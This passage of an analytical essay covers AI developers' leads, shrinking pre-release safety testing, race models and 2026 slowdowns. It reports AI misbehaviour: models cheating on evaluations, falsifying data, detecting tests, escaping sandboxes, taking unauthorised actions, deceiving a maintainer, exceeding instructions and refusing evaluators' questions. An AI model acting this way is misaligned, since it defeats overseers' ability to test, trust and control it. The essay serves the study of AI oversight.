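where *R* is the time between the two companies' releases of equally good models, and each *H* is how long that company waited between finishing its model and releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic took 114 days to get from the end of Mythos's training to the release of Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February. By contrast, Lambert says Chinese developers have often published their weights within a week of finishing. With a four-month lag between releases, a 114-day wait by the leader and a one-week wait by the rival, the true lead would be about seven and a half months.

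The published lag is therefore probably too short for open-weight developers. Between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it could be too short or too long, because all three hold models back. Suppose one company's best released model is 5 points ahead of its rival's. If its internal model is 3 points better than its released one, while the rival's is 8 points better, the two companies are level. If those two figures were swapped, the true lead would be 10 points.

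The formula doesn't work when a company never releases a model. Rivals could still make the same discoveries, hire people who worked on the model or learn from its published results that something is possible. But they couldn't distil it, and its methods would be harder to work out. Keeping the best models internal could therefore slow rivals down just when those models are helping their owner do research. The lag between released models might not change for months, even if the leader's internal models were getting further ahead.

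## How much time is left for safety testing?

OpenAI gave some testers six months to examine GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. By April 2025 testers of its newer models were getting "just days", the Financial Times reported. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* both summarise that report. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that testing time had shrunk across the industry, with some outside testers getting days instead of weeks.

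Exact dates are public for some models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, collects them from testers' reports and from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The table adds the Financial Times figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the case of Claude Mythos 5.1 from Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio tests them for biological risks.

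| Model | Released | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Testers who spoke to the Financial Times | 6 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's red team | about 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
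| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo, AISI | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | by September 2026 | AISI | none |

Most of the fall in testing time had happened by September 2024, half a year before the Financial Times report. METR's testing periods have since risen and fallen between six days and three weeks. AISI's time with Anthropic's models, however, shrank from about a week in late 2025 to three working days in February 2026, and it had none with Mythos 5.1. These are only a few releases, and many developers never publish how long testers had.

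Testers of the same model can also get very different amounts of time. METR spent about three weeks on o3, while some of the people who spoke to the Financial Times reportedly had less than a week. Testers cannot always make full use of the time they are given. Apollo had fast access to Astra for only two of its three days. AISI wrote that limited time had reduced the depth of its work on Astra.

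All but the first two figures are for testing by outside organisations. Developers do most of the testing themselves, often starting on unfinished versions, and they rarely publish how long it takes. A three-day outside test may therefore follow months of internal testing or very little.

### What testers do

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes several kinds of test. The quickest are sets of questions that a computer grades. In others, the model produces a long piece of work, such as a laboratory protocol, or acts as an agent in a simulated company network. In red-teaming, experts attack the model's safeguards to find weaknesses. In uplift studies, volunteers attempt a task with and without AI, and the testers measure how much the AI helped.

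A developer can run the question sets overnight. Finding out what a model can do at its best takes much longer, because the result depends on the tools, instructions and computing budget that testers give it. In late 2024, AISI found that the best software outside developers had built around models raised success on a programming test by almost 40%, but someone had to write that software first. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that models kept improving on simulated network attacks up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and would probably have improved further. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, an attempt of that length would cost between $800 and $4,000, depending on how many of the tokens were output.

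GPT-4 is the best-known example of a model whose abilities took time to find. Testers discovered some concerning ones only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), which summarises the Financial Times report. The summary doesn't identify these abilities. Testers in 2022 had little experience with such models, so people who now know what to look for would probably find the same abilities sooner. Their experience would help less with an ability that no earlier model had.

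Rare behaviour takes many attempts to find. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. A tester who made only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of independent runs, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*),

which is roughly 3/*p*. For *p* = 0.0017 that is about 1,760 runs. If each run takes an hour and the developer allows 20 at a time, the test takes nearly four days, longer than Apollo's whole window. Axios found that testers often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on use, so they cannot always speed this up by running more attempts at once.

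Expert trials depend on people and sometimes on laboratory work, some of which testers can prepare in advance. For instance, SecureBio recruited 36 virologists to answer its questions, and OpenAI can compare each new model with their scores. But an uplift study needs volunteers to use the new model itself. As a precaution, OpenAI classified Astra as highly capable in biology based on faster tests, and noted that laboratory studies might later change that judgement. This approach saves time if the developer already has safeguards strong enough for the worst case.

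Long agent tasks also limit how quickly safety testing can be done. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser without their help. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. More chips could have run other attempts in parallel, but the second stage could not begin until the experts had checked the first.

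When testers find a problem, the developer has to fix it and someone has to test the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way around its safeguards that worked on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside red teams had confirmed this, but AISI could not properly verify the final version.

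Better safeguards make this stage longer. AISI found that breaking the safeguards of one model took 40 times as much expert effort as breaking those of another released six months earlier. At that ratio, a check that once took an expert an hour would take a full working week, and the expert might have to repeat it after every fix.

### A three-week test in a shorter cycle

Suppose a careful test takes three weeks, and testers find a fault that takes two weeks to fix and one week to retest. The table compares a developer that releases a model every 60 days with one that releases a model every 180 days.

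| | 60-day cycle | 180-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Three-week test as a share of the cycle | 35% | 12% |
| Test, fix and retest as a share of the cycle | 70% | 23% |
| Days left for other work if nothing overlaps | 18 | 138 |
| Days of first-round testing per year | 128 | 43 |

No developer could build a frontier model in the 18 days left in the short cycle, so developers have to start on the next model while testers are still examining the last one. Testing then delays each release by three weeks, or about 0.8 ECI points of progress at the field's average pace, without reducing the number of releases. However, the test results are harder to act on because they arrive when the next model is already well under way.

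If an ability takes two months to discover, a developer on the 60-day cycle would find it just as the next model came out. On the 180-day cycle, the developer would still have four months to deal with it before the next release. At the roughly monthly pace of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, a three-week test would take up most of the time between releases.

Several companies may also need outside testers at the same time. By early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 were all out, as Willison noted. If a thorough test takes four people three weeks, a team of eight, for example, can test two models at a time. If three developers offer access in the same three weeks, the team has 24 person-weeks for work that needs 36, so it must skip one model or cut every test by a third. If all three offer only the same one week, the team can do 22% of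 the work.

METR already makes such choices. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because of limited capacity, METR may measure a model some time after its release or not at all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers hire outside assessors partly to get extra capacity during intensive testing. Those assessors have less capacity to offer each developer when the developers' busiest periods coincide.

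Difficult tests are also getting more expensive. The testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark, based on serious software flaws that nobody had published. Information about one such flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000, and the bidders include governments, among them Russia's and North Korea's. A benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it. Each flaw would also be less useful as a test once someone published it.

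### Testing before internal use

Safety tests completed before release may still come too late, because the developer's staff may already have used the model for months. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can cause unacceptable harm and that thieves could steal an unreleased model's weights. It therefore recommends testing for dangerous abilities earlier in development.

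Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. Such a delay gives testers time to protect the public from misuse, but it doesn't limit what the model does inside the company. AI Futures Notes tentatively argues against delaying public release unless the developer also slows internal use and development. Otherwise, the company keeps using a strong model to build its successors while outsiders learn little about it.

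Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. OpenAI then tightened its internal rules. Before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, it had to pass tests of its behaviour and complete a period of restricted use. OpenAI has published the order of these steps but not how long they took.

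*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 11 November 2026) proposes a fixed minimum period for safety testing. A developer would send an auditor a short code that identifies the exact weights and, for a set number of days, could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Ten days is a sixth of a 60-day cycle, but a 90-day wait would be longer than the cycle, so researchers would usually work with a model at least one generation old.

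The proposal lets the developer keep training the model during the wait. If the wait also stopped training, annawang argues, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. But if training continues, the version in use after the wait is no longer the newest, and the developer would have to submit the newer version separately.

METR has started to assess companies as well as individual models. METR (2025) announced periodic reviews of the risk that each developer loses control of its AI systems. For the first review, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own, on a small scale, without people knowing. Periodic reviews don't have to fit into the last days before a launch,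 but a new model can appear between reviews.

### Can developers test faster without testing less?

In 2025 OpenAI defended its shorter tests by citing automated tools and its testing of nearly finished models. Developers can also argue that a new version differs little from the last, so most earlier findings still apply.

Automation makes some tests much faster. For one part of its search for jailbreaks in Astra, OpenAI used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. A thousand of these chips would finish that work in just over eight days. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. No human team could have checked that many tasks in a few weeks. In October 2026, Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reported that Anthropic's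 automated system had found weaknesses in the company's safety filters within 48 hours and done better than people on nearly all the tests. Automation helps less when a computer cannot recognise success, for example when testers need to know whether a novice could follow a biological protocol.

Testing an earlier version of a model is useful only if the final version is similar. AISI tested one version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and later received a newer one with the same name. The newer version completed AISI's second simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so the first result was no longer a reliable guide to the model's abilities.

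The size of the step between named versions also varies, and a developer cannot know that a step is small until it has tested the new model. Anthropic found Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, so findings about the older model probably remained useful. Astra came out ten weeks after the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol and was much better than Sol at some dangerous tasks. It broke through 10 of 22 software barriers like those OpenAI uses to contain its models, while Sol had broken through one.

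Older tests also stop working as models improve. OpenAI is retiring two of its three hardest biology tests and thinks two others may have become too easy. A founder of the security company Armadin said its agents passed every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Automating an old test gives results sooner, but a score near 100% cannot show how far a model's abilities exceed what the test can measure.

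METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it has become to measure a model's capabilities. METR (2026) used software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, but Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. For example, it extracted hidden code that contained the answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

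| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. METR's own test could no longer establish that the new model was not far ahead of existing ones, so METR had to assume it. This was reasonable for Sol, but the assumption would be wrong for a model that made an unusually large jump in capability.

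More time would not solve every problem, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. At the same reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% of Apollo's samples, against 28% for GPT-5.5. Because of this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Apollo had faced a similar difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 and gave no formal assessment, because it expected suitable experiments to take a long time to develop. A longer window would have allowed Apollo to build those experiments, but they might not have worked.

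METR adds that a test before release cannot show whether training has taught a model to hide its misbehaviour, and that testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out. Testing after release is not a full substitute either. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not evaluate Claude Fable 5 properly because it refused some of their questions or passed them to a weaker model.

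### How much of the change comes from competition?

The Financial Times linked OpenAI's shorter tests to competition, and TechBriefly mentioned pressure from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. The testers who complained had seen the process from inside, but outsiders have no record of how OpenAI chose its release dates. Still, developers time launches against each other, and a lead can disappear within days, so a company has a strong reason to keep its release date when a test runs late.

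A developer under competitive pressure can still give outsiders more time, without moving the launch, by letting them start on an earlier version. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, giving METR one of METR's longest testing windows despite heavy competitive pressure that month. METR received its first version on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release and one day after xAI's Grok 4 took the ECI record from OpenAI.

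Security concerns may explain some of the lost testing time. During AISI's tests, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept harmful code. Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls. A few weeks later, it released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access first. The incident may have been the reason, but Ticong could not establish why Anthropic treated the new model differently.

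Outside testers also depend on the developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that this leads to short testing windows and limited access. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on Sol, for example, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review.

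Shorter tests are partly a result of more frequent releases. A company that runs two six-week tests a year spends as much time testing as one that runs twelve one-week tests. Frequent tests can be better at catching gradual changes, but each one leaves less time to find an ability that takes weeks to draw out. Competition has probably done a lot to encourage frequent releases, but it explains less well why one outside team gets three weeks and another gets three days.

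### Minimum periods and access rules

The European Union has the clearest published standard. Its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to miclchen, the code describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. AEF-1, a separate standard for evaluations, says that substantially new systems often need at least that long.

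METR got access to GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before the release and spent three weeks of that time on its evaluation. Every later window in the table was shorter. This doesn't prove that the developers departed from the code, because their own tests may have lasted longer. The code also describes such a period only as "appropriate", which leaves room for exceptions.

The laws set no minimum number of days for testing. AI Futures Notes summarises the main ones. The AI Act requires evaluations and risk assessments for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 requires developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a report before publicly releasing a frontier model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The report must cover catastrophic risks, the developer's tests and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements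 from the start of 2027. A developer can meet a duty to report outside testing even if the testing lasted only three days, provided the report is truthful.

Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than they do consumer products or companies' accounts. Governments can still intervene in a particular release. According to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026 at the US government's request and planned to make it generally available within weeks.

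## Can a leader afford to slow down?

A developer that slows down for safety gives up some of its lead. Whether it stays ahead depends on how close its rivals are and what they do in the meantime. Researchers modelled this choice long before any company faced it. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016.

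### How a race wears down safety

In this model, *n* teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins the race. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a less capable team can easily catch up by cutting safety.

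A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 1 a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose two teams can see each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. The follower gains from this if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which is what it expects from letting the leader win. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

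*s* = Δ/*e*,

up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. With *e* = 0.5 it can afford 0.6. A closer rival leaves less room for safety.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of *c*/(*ne* − *e* + 1). If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose μ/(*ne*). The table uses these formulas with μ = 2.

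| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if no capability is known | If each team knows its own | If all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams increase the danger because each one is less likely to win and the top two are usually closer together. Knowledge of capabilities also increases it, because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks and a leader that can see a close rival cannot be very cautious. The effect of making capabilities public is less consistent, though. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, 78% if each knows only its own, and 67% if both know each other's as well.

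These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that each step towards safety reduces speed by the same amount, and that all teams agree about the risk. In frontier AI, the developer in second place still earns money, and developers race again with every model. Some safety work also improves the product, since customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions.

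Later models qualify the results. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, varies how long the race lasts. If the race can be won soon, teams that ignore safety come out ahead at society's expense. But teams' interests conflict with society's only under certain combinations of risk and timing, and in some long races society would gain from more risk-taking. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager let teams divide their spending between safety and performance. A large enough subsidy to one team could make disaster very unlikely. But helping a team that was only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often made things worse, so a small advantage for the more careful company is not always good for safety.

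### Spending a lead or defending it

*Racing to the Precipice* treats a lead as time a developer can use for safety work. A company four months ahead could use most of that time to test its model and still finish first. But a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can see the same lead as a reason to keep going, because stopping might let a less careful one win.

Roger Dearnaley makes this argument with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If things have an 80% chance of going well when your company moves quickly, and a 60% chance when another company does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But slowing down without stopping could make one more likely. Suppose a slower pace raised the company's own chance to 90% but let a rival finish first with probability *q*. The overall chance of a good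 outcome would be 90% − 30% × *q*, which is above 80% if *q* is below a third. If the slower pace raised the company's chance only to 82%, *q* would have to be below about 9%.

The answer therefore depends on how much the extra time improves safety and how likely a rival is to take the lead. It also depends on how careful the company thinks it is compared with its rivals, because two developers that each believe they are the careful one will both keep going.

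Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a different use for a lead in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says a leading company can start a "Race to the Top" by showing that safe practices are possible. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He also admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

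Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety. A company can also set an example from second place, as Amodei accepts, so the wish to raise standards is a weak reason for a leader to defend every week of its lead.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both take their rivals' behaviour into account in their safety policies. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than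 the other developer's.

The reasoning is that a second dangerous system adds less risk than the first. If criminals can already get help from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal to help them prevents less harm. But this reasoning lets every developer measure itself against the least careful one. If a rival blocked half of all dangerous requests, a company that used to block 95% could drop to 60% and still block more than the rival. A third company could then compare itself with both. The requirement not to increase overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

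Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety measures. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development if it both considers the risk of catastrophe significant and believes it has a significant lead. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

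This is close to the rule *s* = Δ/*e*, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. But clear leads are now rare. Anthropic's public lead in November 2026 lasted at most eight days, and only the companies know how far apart their internal models are. A company that wanted to avoid a delay could nearly always say that its lead was too small.

OpenAI made a firmer statement in September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and that its framework required this. The statement doesn't mention rivals, although Lehane also asked for shared standards on when developers should slow down.

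### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the second half of 2026, while their rivals were close behind.

| Date | Developer | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning on frontier models | 2 weeks | An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
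| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | about 7 weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra | The model sometimes went beyond its instructions |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | at least 6 weeks | Better security and alignment, with no incident |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety after the August escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment for testing software. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026) gave the length of the pause that followed, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the dates of the September pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which also made it more likely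 to do things nobody had authorised.

The September pause had little effect on OpenAI's position, although OpenAI says it came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. If all progress had stopped during both training pauses, OpenAI would have lost 25 days, or about one ECI point at the field's average pace. Six weeks after training resumed, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first place. We can't know whether OpenAI would otherwise have been clearly ahead.

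The pauses probably also wasted less compute than it seems. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was so short of chips that September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that short of chips can use at least some of its idle training chips to serve customers.

OpenAI stopped after things had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, was a precaution. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and related work, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. If that transfer lasts, it may slow Anthropic's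 model development more than the delay does, since those staff would otherwise have been improving models after January.

Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Other uses, including safety research, can go ahead. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment.

Outsiders can do little to check how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the compute on post-training them, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that faking a delay would be risky after such a public statement, because an employee would probably expose it.

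Anthropic could also afford to wait. Less than two weeks earlier, it had raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). This suggests investors didn't expect the delay to do much harm, though a single morning's trading is weak evidence.

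### Why six weeks can mean three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. At the same pace, two to three days of progress is about a tenth of a point.

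The two figures measure different things. Anthropic could lose at most 1.6 points, and only if all its progress stopped for six weeks. But only one pretraining run starts later, and researchers keep testing ideas and improving existing models, still with AI's help.

A delayed run can also make up some of the lost time. If a developer's compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it has about 19% more after six weeks. A run that would have taken 90 days if started in November then takes about 76 if started in January, which recovers two of the six weeks. If researchers find better methods in the meantime, the run recovers more time. This assumes the new chips arrive on time and the company gives the run the same share of them.

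The lasting effect on Anthropic's position depends on whether leads compound. In the gap equation from earlier, a loss of 1.6 points grows or shrinks at the rate *a* − *s*, where *a* is the feedback from being ahead and *s* is here the rate of catch-up. With *a* = 0.5 and *s* = 2, the loss shrinks to 0.4 points after a year. With *a* = 2.5, it grows to 2.6. A short pause therefore does a leader little lasting harm while catch-up is stronger than feedback, but the harm grows over time if AI-assisted research makes feedback stronger than catch-up.

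A wait before using new models for research works differently because it applies to every generation. The table shows how much such waits delay several milestones in the AI Futures Project's model. The figures for automated research and office work come from Lifland, and those for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

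| Wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because delays accumulate across model generations. A model that starts helping researchers two weeks late also delays its successor, which then has its own wait. But the total is less than the sum of the waits, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of Claude before a critical level. If research stopped completely during six 14-day waits, the total delay would be 84 days, more than twice the delay Gould and Bostock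 found for superintelligence.

Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so they do not confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. They also assume that the rule holds throughout the period in which AI takes over research. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI research will probably become fully automated in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

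Häggström finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and Gould and Bostock conclude that even the longer wait would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in an earlier essay. Anthropic can follow the 14-day rule largely because such a short wait slows its research so little. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one, two weeks without it would set the company back by about a tenth of an ECI point.

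### Proposals for slowing down together

A developer loses less by slowing down if its rivals do the same. In September 2026, Amodei publicly asked the industry to slow its pace. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day, but that Nvidia's chief executive opposed the idea and neither the US nor the Chinese government took it up.

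Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would require developers to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run if the risk was unacceptable. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors, and a government agency could extend the wait.

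Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Both want more time for safety but disagree about how much is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks that would take many years.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is

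exp(−average log *p*),

where *p* is the probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next in a text. A model that always gives the right token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. Lower is better.

Perplexity is harder to fake than a written safety argument because others can recalculate it, but a limit based on it would have serious weaknesses. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could comply with the limit. Perplexity also doesn't measure gains from later training, and companies would need to calculate it in the same way. Larsen and colleagues support such a limit only as a less effective addition to other measures.

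Constantin observes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies later fill in the details, but until they do, no developer can break the rule because it sets no specific limit.

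OpenAI has been more concrete about training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would become safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies can use for AI research.

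The White House accord has the nearest deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, and auditing alone does not slow anyone down. But an agreement to slow down would need someone to check compliance, and the auditors might eventually do that.

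### Who gains, who stays out and who checks

Leading companies have an interest in some of these rules. A limit at today's level of capability would preserve today's ranking, and a large company can pay for audits more easily than a small one. Lehane wants the requirements to apply only to the few well-funded developers at the frontier, which would spare newcomers until they caught up. Opponents such as Nvidia, which might sell fewer chips in a slowdown, have interests too.

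Amodei has proposed both a general limit on capability and a waiting period. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it mainly restrains the company in front. If a developer four months behind has no model advanced enough for the rule to cover, it can narrow the gap by using its newest model for research at once while the leader waits. A leader that only wants to protect its position should therefore prefer the general limit.

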